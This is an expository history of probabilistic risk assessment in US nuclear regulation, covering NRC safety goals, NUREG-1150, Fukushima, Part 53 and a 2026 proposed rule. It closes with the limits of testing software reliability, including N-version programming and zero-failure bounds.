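The Lewis panel had complained that the Reactor Safety Study's summary mixed an estimate of risk with an argument that the risk was acceptable. The NRC separated the two in August 1986 with a policy statement on safety goals. The statement set two numerical objectives, each at 0.1 percent of a risk that people already faced.

| Harm | Who it covers | Approximate risk from other causes, per year | Goal for reactor accidents, per year |
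|---|---|---|---|
| Early death | Average person within 1 mile of the plant boundary | 5 × 10⁻⁴ (all other accidents) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Death from cancer | Average person within 10 miles | 2 × 10⁻³ (all other cancers) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The commissioners chose to compare mean estimates with these goals so that rare, very high values would count. They also proposed that the frequency of a large release be below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year.

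An engineer can't easily use the risk to an average neighbor when choosing a pump. The NRC therefore came to use two simpler measures, a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year and a large early release frequency of 10⁻⁵. The second counts releases that occur before people nearby can evacuate. If early deaths come only from such releases, the first goal is met as long as a person within a mile has less than a 5 percent chance of dying in one:

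10⁻⁵ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year.

Similarly, a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ meets the cancer goal if each accident gives the average person within 10 miles less than a 2 percent chance of a fatal cancer. The NRC's studies estimated lower chances than these.

Both goals limit the risk to an individual, so they are the same for a plant with 1,000 neighbors and one with a million. They also set no limit on contaminated land or on the number of people who would have to move. A plant could meet both goals even if a rare accident there would make a large area uninhabitable.

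### A study of five plants and an examination of every plant

By February 1984 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had a draft of *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, which covered the state of the method and its use in regulation. The agency then prepared *Severe Accident Risks*, usually called NUREG-1150, as a full replacement for the Reactor Safety Study, and published the final version in December 1990. The new study covered the Surry and Peach Bottom plants, as the earlier one had, and added Sequoyah, Grand Gulf and Zion.

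There was little direct evidence on how a containment would respond to a melting core. The NRC's first draft, in 1987, drew criticism for how it used expert judgment, so the analysts adopted a formal procedure. They picked the questions that mattered most to the results, recruited panels of experts from different institutions, and trained them to express their beliefs as probabilities. The experts studied the evidence and presented their reasoning to one another, and then each gave a separate probability distribution in an interview. The analysts recorded the experts' reasons and averaged the distributions with equal weights.

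Averaging the experts' answers with equal weights met the Lewis panel's objection to the geometric mean. If one expert thinks a containment fails in one accident out of 100 and another says one in 10,000, the equal-weight average is about one in 200, whereas the geometric mean is one in 1,000. The average stays high enough to reflect the possibility that the more pessimistic expert is right. It follows the panel's formula for combining models, treating each expert's answer as a model and giving each the same degree of belief. Choosing equal weights is itself a judgment, and experts who rely on the same few experiments may all be wrong in the same way.

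The estimates for accidents that began inside the plant, apart from fires, were as follows.

| Plant | 5 percent bound | Median | Mean | 95 percent bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surry | 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Peach Bottom | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The medians were lower than in 1975, by a factor of about three at Surry and 16 at Peach Bottom. Bartel attributes the lower risk in the new study to more than 15 years of additional research and operating data. Some of the decrease came from changes to the plants and some from changes in the analysis.

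The upper bound for Surry is 19 times the lower one, a slightly narrower range than the factor of 25 that the Lewis panel had rejected as too small in 1978. The analysts had better evidence, which could justify a narrower range. But the range reflects only uncertainty about what is in the model, so it doesn't account for accidents missing from it.

The separate analyses of fires and earthquakes show how much this can matter. The mean frequency of core damage from fires at Peach Bottom was about 2 × 10⁻⁵, more than four times the figure in the table. For earthquakes, the analysts used two sets of estimates of how often the ground would shake. One gave a mean core damage frequency of 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ at Peach Bottom and the other 3.1 × 10⁻⁶. The NRC published both, which was more candid about disagreement than the single small number of 1975.

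The NRC also acted on the panel's criticism of peer review. It had an outside committee examine a second draft from April 1989, and listed Norman Rasmussen among the members.

The agency meanwhile set out to extend risk studies from a few plants to all of them. In November 1988 it asked all owners to search their plants for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and in 1991 it widened the request to cover earthquakes, fires and other external causes. Nearly all owners answered the first request with a PRA. The estimated core damage frequencies for accidents that started inside the plant differed by a factor of more than 100, even among plants with similar reactors, because pumps, power supplies and cooling water arrangements differed. Some of the variation came from the analysts' assumptions, so the results were a poor basis for ranking plants. They were more useful for finding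 particular weaknesses, and owners identified several hundred improvements to equipment and procedures.

### Risk-informed decisions and a worked example

Once nearly every plant had a PRA, owners wanted to use it when asking the NRC to change their licenses. In August 1995 the commissioners issued a policy statement that supported more use of PRA in all regulatory matters, "in a manner that complements the NRC's deterministic approach". They wanted the staff to use PRA to support new requirements and to reduce unnecessary conservatism in existing ones.

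Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC issued in 1998, turned this policy into a procedure. A proposed change must satisfy five principles. It must comply with the regulations unless the owner requests an exemption or a rule change, be consistent with defense in depth, and keep sufficient safety margins. Any increase in risk must be small, and the owner must monitor the effects afterward. The guide sets numerical limits only for the increase in risk.

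| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Increase in large early release frequency, per reactor-year | Normal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | The NRC considers the change, usually without a calculation of the plant's total |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | The NRC considers the change if total core damage frequency is below 10⁻⁴ and total large early release frequency is below 10⁻⁵ |
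| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | The NRC does not normally allow the change |

Take a plant with a core damage frequency of 4 × 10⁻⁵, the same as Surry's mean in NUREG-1150. Its owner wants more time to repair a diesel generator while the reactor is running. Suppose core damage occurs at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year while one diesel is disconnected, and the change would add 11.4 days of such work each year. The average frequency then rises by

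(2 × 10⁻⁴ − 4 × 10⁻⁵) × 11.4 / 365 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year.

This is in the middle band. The new total is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is below 10⁻⁴, so the NRC can consider the change.

The owner then has to check the containment. If 4 percent of the additional core damage leads to a large early release, the frequency of such releases rises by 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is also in the middle band. If the diesel powers equipment that protects the containment and the share is 50 percent, the increase is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the NRC would normally refuse.

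Uncertainty about the total can also affect whether a change qualifies. Suppose the owner's figure of 4 × 10⁻⁵ omits fires, and a later analysis adds another 6 × 10⁻⁵ for them. The total after the change is then 1.05 × 10⁻⁴, and the same increase no longer qualifies. The guide therefore requires owners to consider causes that their PRA leaves out.

In what the NRC calls a risk-informed decision, a change that passes the numerical test may still fail on the other principles. If the longer repair time would leave the plant relying on a single diesel during storm season, a reviewer can object that the plant has lost too much redundancy, even if the calculated average risk is acceptable. The NRC might accept the change if the owner agreed to do no other work on the power supply during the repair and to track how often the diesels fail afterward.

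### Can the numbers justify weaker rules?

Critics worried, with some justification, that owners would mostly use PRA to get rid of requirements. Bartel describes an industry program that began in 1981 and by 1984 had concluded that severe accidents were very unlikely and less harmful than earlier studies had indicated. The industry used these conclusions to try to prevent new rules on severe accidents. Owners also decide which changes to propose, and they have more reason to look for costly requirements that add little safety than for gaps that would cost money to fill.

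The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that plant risk assessments treated aging as harmless, assumed that reactor vessels could not fail, and treated workers as much less prone to error than experience showed. Embrittlement, the gradual weakening of steel under radiation, had forced the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts to close. Minarick and Kukielka had found no trend in significant precursors with plant age, but their records ended in 1979, when most American plants were young. A PRA that ignores aging may underestimate both the total risk and the effect of reducing inspections of old pipes.

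The NRC replied that a favorable risk estimate could not justify a change by itself, because the plant would still have to maintain defense in depth and safety margins. The NRC could reject a proposal to remove one of two independent barriers even if the calculated core damage frequency rose by only 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year. This approach deals well with incomplete analyses, since the second barrier may stop an accident that the analysts did not imagine. It is less effective against gradual erosion of safety. The guide has no numerical test for adequate defense in depth, so the outcome depends on the reviewers. A plant that starts at 4 × 10⁻⁵ could also add eleven increases of 5 × 10⁻⁶, each of which might look small, before its total reached the limit of 10⁻⁴. For this reason, the guide tells owners to track the cumulative effect.

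Some of the Lewis panel's criticisms still had no full answer in 1998. Nobody could show that the list of accidents was complete. The NRC had responded in part after Three Mile Island by requiring procedures based on symptoms, such as water too close to boiling, so that a crew could protect the core before working out what had gone wrong. These procedures can help even in an accident that no analyst has listed. Errors of commission remained difficult to estimate, and most plant studies left them out or covered only a few.

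Outsiders still had trouble checking the calculations. Owners gave the NRC summaries of their plant examinations and kept the full models, which they continued to revise. The guide required a PRA to be good enough for the decision it supported, but in 1998 the agency had no general standard for judging that. It issued separate guidance on the technical adequacy of PRAs in 2004.

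## Fukushima and the new licensing rules, 2011 to 2026

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off the northeast coast of Japan. Three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant were running, and their control rods stopped the fission reaction within seconds. The shaking cut the plant off from the grid, and its emergency diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami some 14 meters high flooded the site. The cores of all three reactors melted over the next few days, and the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people.

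### How one wave defeated the backups

The plant's original design basis was a tsunami of 3.1 meters, the height that a tsunami from an earthquake in Chile had reached on that coast in 1960. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), later raised the figure to about 6 meters. The ground around Units 1 to 4 was 10 meters above the sea, and the 2011 wave covered it with several meters of water.

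Most of the diesels and switchgear (the panels that connect power supplies to equipment) were in basements or on ground floors. Only one of the site's 13 emergency diesels kept supplying power, an air-cooled unit at Unit 6 that operators used to save Units 5 and 6. Two other air-cooled diesels stayed dry but could not deliver power because their switchgear flooded. The flood also disabled the batteries at Units 1 and 2, which left the operators without instruments. It wrecked the pumps that carried heat to the sea.

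Under the single-failure criterion, a reactor had to survive the loss of one of its diesels, but Units 1 to 4 lost all of theirs at once in the flood. Under a Japanese safety guide, designers did not have to consider a long loss of alternating-current power, because the grid or a diesel was expected to return soon. The design-basis argument covered a 6-meter wave but not a 14-meter one. Engineers call this a cliff-edge effect, in which a slightly more severe event makes the outcome abruptly worse. A wave just below 10 meters would have damaged the seawater pumps near the shore, but the actual wave was a few meters higher and reached nearly everything.

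PRA can include floods, but Japanese owners had mostly studied accidents that began inside the plant. Suppose such a study gives a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, and a wave above ground level arrives once in 1,000 years and melts the core half the time. The flood contributes

10⁻³ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year,

or 500 times the published figure. These numbers are invented, but the interval is not far-fetched, since geologists had found deposits from a great tsunami in the year 869. In 2008 TEPCO itself had calculated that a large earthquake off Fukushima could send a wave of up to 15.7 meters onto the site. It asked for more study and did not raise its defenses. The scenario was therefore missing from the analysis because people doubted the evidence for it, and not because nobody had thought of it.

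The accident also exposed a weakness in measuring risk one reactor at a time, as most risk studies did. Suppose three reactors on a site each have a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year. If their accidents are independent, the probability that all three cores are damaged in the same year is 10⁻¹⁵. If the only cause is a flood that always strikes all three, the probability is 10⁻⁵, even though the frequency per reactor is the same. At Fukushima the accidents also made one another worse. An explosion at Unit 1 damaged a cable that workers had just laid to bring power to Unit 2, and hydrogen from Unit 3 flowed through shared pipes into Unit 4 and exploded there.

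In March 2012 the NRC ordered American reactor owners to keep portable pumps and generators where floods and earthquakes would not destroy them, and to plan for losing power at every reactor on a site at the same time. Owners had to assume this loss whatever its cause, so the order did not depend on estimates of how often it would happen.

### Predicted and observed accident rates

By March 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and the cores of five had melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. This gives

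5 / 14,500 = 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year,

or one in about 2,900. The Reactor Safety Study's median had been one in 20,000. But the three melts at Fukushima had one cause, so a fair statistical test should count three accidents:

3 / 14,500 = 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year,

or one in about 4,800. Someone who also counts partial melting, as at the Fermi plant in 1966, gets a higher rate. The next table shows how surprising three accidents would be at various true frequencies, if accidents happen independently and at a constant rate.

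| Assumed frequency per reactor-year | Expected accidents in 14,500 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ (the NRC's benchmark) | 1.5 | 18 percent |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ (the 1975 median) | 0.7 | 4 percent |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.15 | 0.05 percent |

The record is compatible with a worldwide average of one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years, casts doubt on one in 20,000, and nearly rules out one in 100,000. But stopping the count just after an accident makes the rate look higher. By 2026 the total had reached about 20,000 reactor-years with no further core melts, which lowers the observed rate to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ and raises the 4 percent in the table to 8 percent.

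M. V. Ramana, a physicist who studies nuclear policy, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2011 that severe accidents had happened far more often than risk assessments predicted. In *Empires Built on Sand* (2021), he and the sociologist John Downer went further, arguing that nobody can know such low probabilities well enough to base policy on them. The operating record is too short to measure them directly. Analysts can calculate them only by assuming that their list of possible accidents is nearly complete and that they have found the important dependencies, and no test can confirm either assumption to the required accuracy. Downer has contrasted reactors with airliners, which also have to meet extremely low failure rates. Airliners fly so many hours, and their designs change so slowly, that experience can show whether the claimed rates were about right.

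Defenders of PRA reply that the worldwide average describes no actual plant. Chernobyl's reactor could gain power as its cooling water turned to steam, and it had no Western-style containment. A plant far from the sea has no tsunami risk. Owners have also changed their plants after each accident, so the old rate should overstate the present danger. Downer's earlier paper *Disowning Fukushima* (2014) collected arguments of this sort: that the assessment had not failed, that its failure had no bearing on other plants, that people had broken the rules, or that engineers had since fixed the problem. He objected that defenders could use these arguments after any accident, so no accident would ever count against the method.

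The world average is a poor estimate for a particular plant, as the defenders say, but excluding the accidents that seem irrelevant also removes most of the evidence. American reactors have run for about 4,600 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without a core melt, which shows with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about one per 1,500 reactor-years. A claim that the rate is one per 10,000 or lower still has to rest mainly on analysis, as von Hippel pointed out in 1978. The three accidents each had a different cause, but this gives little reassurance because the next one may have a different cause again.

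### A longer list, or a list made from frequencies

The International Atomic Energy Agency responded to the problem by adding accidents to the deterministic list. Its 2012 design standard, revised in 2016, requires designers to consider "design extension conditions". These are accidents worse than the design-basis accidents, either because more equipment fails, as in a complete loss of alternating-current power, or because the core melts. Designers may analyze these conditions with realistic models instead of conservative ones, but they must still show that the plant keeps radioactive releases within acceptable limits. They must also "practically eliminate" accidents that would cause an early or very large release, by making them physically impossible or showing with high confidence that they are extremely unlikely.

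Regulators had already extended the design basis one accident at a time with the American rules on failed shutdowns and blackouts. The international standard made this a general duty for new designs. Designers use judgment, deterministic analysis and PRA together to list the additional accidents to consider, so a plant must be able to cope with some accidents even if their calculated frequency is very low. The list still includes only accidents that someone has thought of.

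The American nuclear industry took a different route in the Licensing Modernization Project, which the Department of Energy partly funded. Its method is set out in *NEI 18-04* (2019), a guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The NRC endorsed the guide in June 2020 for reactors not cooled by ordinary water. A designer first uses PRA to find accident sequences and estimate their frequencies. Each sequence's frequency then determines its category and the largest dose it is allowed to cause.

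| Category | Frequency of the whole sequence, per plant-year | Target for the 30-day dose at the site boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | 10⁻² or more | At most 1 rem |
| Design-basis event | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² | From 1 rem at the frequent end to 25 rem at the rare end |
| Beyond-design-basis event | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ | From 25 rem to 750 rem |

The targets form a descending line like Farmer's. The unit is a plant-year, so the analysis can include a sequence that damages several reactors on one site.

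A hypothetical reactor loses its main cooling once in 20 years. A commercial-grade blower then cools it, and if the blower fails, a passive air-cooling system takes over. Each of these two backups fails once in 100 attempts.

| Sequence after the loss of main cooling | Frequency per year | Category |
|---|---|---|
| The blower works | 5 × 10⁻² | Anticipated operational occurrence |
| The blower fails, passive cooling works | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Design-basis event |
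| Both fail | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Beyond-design-basis event |

The designer derives the design-basis accidents only after this. For each design-basis event, the designer decides which equipment to classify as safety-related, the class with the strictest quality requirements. The designer then repeats the analysis conservatively, assuming that no other equipment works. If the passive system is the safety-related one, the design-basis accident is a loss of main cooling with no blower, and the dose must stay below 25 rem. This reverses the order of the 1960s, when regulators chose the accident first and left its frequency unstated. It fits the design-basis accidents to the specific reactor, but the categories now depend on failure rates for equipment that may never have run in a power plant. Applicants must also assess defense in depth separately.

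### Part 53

In 2019 Congress directed the NRC to write licensing rules that would suit any reactor technology. The NRC issued the final rules, Part 53 of Title 10, in March 2026, and they took effect on April 29. They are an alternative to the older Parts 50 and 52. According to the NRC's *Part 53*, the rules draw heavily on the Licensing Modernization Project. Applicants can use PRA, other systematic risk evaluations, or a combination. The other evaluations could suit a very small reactor, whose designer might be able to show that even the worst release is minor without estimating the frequency of every accident sequence.

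Part 53 keeps design-basis accidents and the 25-rem limit, so an applicant with an excellent risk estimate must still show that safety-related equipment can handle a defined set of accidents. It drops the single-failure criterion because, according to the NRC, the criterion ignores how much a component matters to safety and how likely it is to fail. Part 53 relies instead on risk evaluation, defense in depth, and monitoring of equipment performance. An owner could rely on one very dependable valve instead of two mediocre ones. But the old criterion could be applied without failure records, and a new reactor has few. Its owner may not learn that the valve is less dependable than expected until the plant has run for years.

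The NRC had proposed the rule in October 2024. According to the NRC (2026), it received 152 submissions containing 915 separate comments, and two people sent more than a third of the submissions. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which advocates for advanced reactors, wanted the rule to include broader measures of risk. But according to its *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), risk metrics by themselves cannot provide the "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" that a license requires, and regulators have to combine them with other safety limits.

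### Sorting events by frequency: the proposal of July 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on May 23, 2025, directing the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. He told the agency to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" where feasible, so that safety assessments would focus on "credible, realistic risks". The NRC released its proposed changes on July 1, 2026, and called them the most significant in years, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). It formally published the proposal on July 16.

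The proposal would amend Parts 50 and 52, under which the NRC has licensed every large American power reactor. These rules use the term "design-basis event" to decide which equipment is safety-related, but they don't give a general definition of it. In practice, applicants have taken their events from a list in the NRC's guide for its reviewers, and that list reflects judgment and experience with large water-cooled reactors. The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would define both design-basis and beyond-design-basis events. A draft guide, DG-1454, gives the numbers, which the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) summarized in its July 24 letter, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026).

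| Category | Frequency of the initiating event, per reactor-year | Required treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Design-basis event | 10⁻⁴ or more | Traditional conservative analysis of the safety-related equipment |
| Beyond-design-basis event | 10⁻⁶ to just under 10⁻⁴ | Realistic analysis that may count ordinary equipment the event has not disabled; the applicant must evaluate key uncertainties and cliff-edge effects and show adequate defense in depth and margins |
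| Not credible | Below 10⁻⁶ | None, unless another regulation requires it |

An applicant must use the upper 95 percent bound of an event's estimated frequency, not the central estimate. If the median estimate for a pipe break is 4 × 10⁻⁵ with an error factor of 3, the upper bound is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ and the break is a design-basis event. With an error factor of 2, the bound falls to 8 × 10⁻⁵ and the break moves to the category with more lenient analysis. The rule sensibly rewards better data, but it equally rewards an analyst who claims more precision than the data support, as Rasmussen's group did in 1975.

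Some of these thresholds are also less "data-backed" than others. If an event has never happened, operating experience alone can put an upper bound below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year on its frequency only after about 30,000 reactor-years, more than the world has accumulated. A bound below 10⁻⁶ would require about three million reactor-years. Estimates of frequencies that low have to come from models, pooled records of similar components or, for some natural hazards, geology.

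### Why the NRC chose initiating events

The new categories have nearly the same names as those in *NEI 18-04*, but they classify the initiating event instead of the whole sequence of failures. In the invented reactor above, the loss of main cooling happens once in 20 years, so under DG-1454 it is a design-basis event whatever fails afterward. The sequence in which both cooling systems fail gets no category of its own, though *NEI 18-04* would classify it as a beyond-design-basis event. Three Mile Island began with a loss of feedwater, which every plant expects, and became dangerous because of what failed next.

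The NRC chose to classify initiating events because records of them are easier to obtain and because estimating the frequencies of whole sequences usually takes a full PRA, which Part 50 does not require. Developers who prefer to classify sequences can still do so.

As with Farmer's limit, an analyst could divide one event into several rarer ones, each below a threshold. DG-1454 includes guidance on grouping events, but whether it prevents this depends largely on how strictly reviewers apply it. DG-1454 also has qualitative tests that apply regardless of an event's frequency. A single wrong control input by an operator, or a single failure in a control system, counts as a design-basis event if it could put the plant into an undesirable state.

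The staff compared the thresholds with American operating records and described the effects at a July 8 meeting, recorded in the NRC's transcript *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026). Most events on the traditional list would stay in their current categories. The ejection of a control rod would probably move to a lower category. The loss of a safety-related electrical distribution panel would move up, because it happens about once in 1,000 reactor-years and the old list had not normally included it. That change could be hard for an existing plant to deal with and easier for a new one that relies less on electricity. An owner who adopts the definitions is therefore supposed to adopt all of them, including those that are harder to meet. The definitions would be optional for existing plants and mandatory for applications filed 180 days or more after a final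 rule takes effect.

Applicants would still have to consider two of the oldest accidents in American regulation, however rare they are. The large pipe break has its own rule, and applicants would have to assume a substantial release of radioactive material into the containment, as they have since 1962. The rules on failed shutdowns and blackouts would also remain. At the meeting, committee member Robert Martin worried that applicants might satisfy the shutdown rule by presenting a low frequency estimate from a PRA. The staff replied that the requirement would stand, although such an estimate could support a request for an exemption. Applicants have already sought exemptions, arguing that failed shutdowns would damage the core less than 10⁻⁵ times per reactor-year.

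The thresholds are only in the guide, so an applicant may propose others and justify them. This makes the system less determinate than the executive order's wording suggests. It also lets the NRC correct a poor threshold without another rulemaking.

### Alternatives to prescriptive limits

An owner who wants to depart from a fixed requirement now usually needs an exemption. The owner must show that the change poses no undue risk and that one of six special circumstances applies. Staff told the committee that they often agree with the engineering in a request but then spend a long time deciding which circumstance it fits.

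Proposed sections 50.220 and 52.220 would let applicants and owners offer a risk-informed alternative to an acceptance criterion without showing a special circumstance. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a set of slides for an August 5 public meeting, describes this option as easier to enter but harder to pass, because the alternative must provide the same level of safety as the criterion it replaces. The applicant would have to use a PRA or another systematic risk assessment, maintain defense in depth and safety margins, and have a panel of people who know the plant review the proposal. Gregory Halnon, the committee's chairman, questioned how different the two standards were, since both often depend on the staff's judgment. A numerical limit such as a dose can be compared directly with its replacement, but it is much harder to tell whether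 a new inspection method is exactly as safe as the old one.

Another part of the proposal would let owners use PRA to make some changes without asking the NRC first. Each change would have to raise core damage frequency by less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, half the lowest threshold in Regulatory Guide 1.174, and large early release frequency by less than 5 × 10⁻⁸. The totals would have to stay below 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. A plant that starts at 4 × 10⁻⁵ could make about 120 changes of nearly the maximum size before reaching the first total:

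(10⁻⁴ − 4 × 10⁻⁵) / (5 × 10⁻⁷) = 120.

Owners would also have to maintain defense in depth and safety margins, but the ACRS found little guidance on how to judge whether they had done so. NRC reviewers currently make that judgment before an owner makes a change. The committee advised the agency to focus its early audits on changes that owners had approved themselves.

### Support, criticism and the state of the rule

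The NRC estimates that the whole package would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting. Its staff argue that the old rules make designers of new reactors spend time on accidents that cannot happen in their plants, or on getting exemptions from considering them. The ACRS called the approach to thresholds "viable" and supported the rulemaking in general. But it warned that making such broad changes so quickly could leave contradictions in the text, and that removing prescriptive requirements might create new weaknesses.

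The committee's most substantial objection concerned defense in depth. According to DG-1454, a plant that complies with Part 50 or 52 inherently has enough. The committee agreed for large water-cooled reactors, because the NRC wrote those rules around the ways such reactors had failed. It saw no evident reason to assume the same of a reactor with a different coolant, passive safety systems and little operating history. It asked for guidance on assessing defense in depth separately in such designs, as *NEI 18-04* already requires. The committee also suggested limits on consequences within each category, because frequency alone does not measure risk. An event at 2 × 10⁻⁶ that would contaminate a city would fall into the same category as one at 5 × 10⁻⁵ that would harm nobody, although the first deserves more attention.

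Other critics objected to the order behind the rule. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, warned in May 2025 that the order would compromise the NRC's independence. The agency still decides how much uncertainty to accept in a frequency estimate and whether a design has enough layers of protection. Those judgments are easier to trust if the people making them are not under pressure to approve more reactors.

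The public comment period closed on August 31, 2026. The NRC expected to publish a final rule in December, and in early October the rule was still a proposal.

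## What testing can show about rare failures of software and learned systems, 1986 to 2026

Software does not wear out. Two pumps from the same factory usually break at different times because their bearings and seals wear at different speeds. A program's faults are present from the day it is finished, and every copy has the same ones, so an input that makes one copy give a wrong answer makes them all wrong. A second identical computer protects a plant against a burned-out chip but not against a programming mistake. In the beta-factor model, β for such mistakes is 1.

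A program can have a failure rate because its inputs arrive more or less at random. The rate depends on how often the program receives inputs that trigger its faults, so the same program may be reliable for one user and unreliable for another.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

One remedy, called N-version programming, is to have separate teams write different programs for the same job, run them together and accept the majority's answer. It works very well if the programs fail independently. In 1986 Knight and Leveson reported a large test of that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

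Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After a program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been run on several million tests.

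The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1 percent of the million test cases. If the programs had failed independently at their recorded rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if they form an angle of zero or 180 degrees, but other students accounted for only one of these. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several of them.

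Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, gave a reason why even programmers who never meet will fail together: some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. For two programs written separately,

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, each program fails on a tenth of those, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on the same input once in a million, but here they do so once in 10,000. The second program still helps, but only as much as a second pump with a β of 0.1 would.

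The experiment had limits. The programs were at most about 1,000 lines long and all solved the same problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. Later experiments also found more shared failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson argued that nobody should calculate the benefit of voting by multiplying the programs' failure probabilities, though they never claimed that voting was useless.

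According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), interest in N-version programming has returned because language models have made programs cheap to write. Programs written by a single model, or by models trained on much the same text, have an obvious common source of mistakes. Experimenters will have to count how often such programs fail together.

### The zero-failure bound

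The best result a tester can get is a long run without any failure. If a system fails on a fraction p of trials, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

Setting this chance at 5 percent gives the number of clean trials needed to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below p:

n = ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p.

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system's failure rate is at most p takes about 3/p trials without a failure. That is about 3,000 trials for a rate of one in 1,000 and three million for one in a million. For 99 percent confidence, the requirement is about 4.6/p. If one failure occurs during the test, the 95 percent requirement rises to about 4.7/p. The AEC's contractor used the same reasoning in 1965, with reactor-years in place of trials.

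The bound holds only if testers draw their cases at random from a model of how the device will be used, no result influences another, and a correctness checker catches every failure. EDF Energy (2024) describes this procedure for equipment in nuclear plants.

In civil aviation, a common target for catastrophic failures is fewer than 10⁻⁹ per hour. Even a system that just met this target would have about a 10 percent chance of failing once somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Showing by testing that a system meets the target takes three billion failure-free hours, which is 342,000 years on one computer or 342 years on 1,000 computers.

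Two papers in 1993 examined ways to avoid this problem and found none that worked. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, first considered testing a program, fixing each fault as it appears, and extrapolating the improvement. One program in their data failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years at normal running speed.

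They then considered voting among three versions of a program. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second, two versions fail together about 10⁻⁸ times per hour. If the failures aren't independent, the rate could be as high as 10⁻² per hour. An experiment can't establish which rate is correct. For example, suppose each version fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour and two fail together 10⁻⁷ times per hour, about a thousand times the independent rate. In 100 years of testing, there would be only about an 8 percent chance of seeing even one joint failure.

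Littlewood and Strigini asked what a person with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. Their answer for the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

On the test evidence alone, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. Anyone who expects a million failure-free hours after such a test must have largely believed that before testing began. A developer's good record supports that belief only a little. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the same kind of reasoning gives the next system an 11/12 chance of success, or about an 8 percent chance of failure.

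These results limit what testing can demonstrate. They don't show that software fails more often than 10⁻⁹ per hour, and some software may well be that reliable.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that seldom receive an input. If each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected testing time before one failure at the aviation target is more than a million years for a system that gets ten inputs a second, but 16 days for a system that gets one a month.

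### Software in nuclear protection systems

A reactor's protection system, which triggers a shutdown, comes close to this exception. It has to act only when something has gone wrong, so engineers express its reliability as a probability of failure on demand and can simulate many years of demands in a short time. They also know the correct response, because every simulated accident should end in a shutdown.

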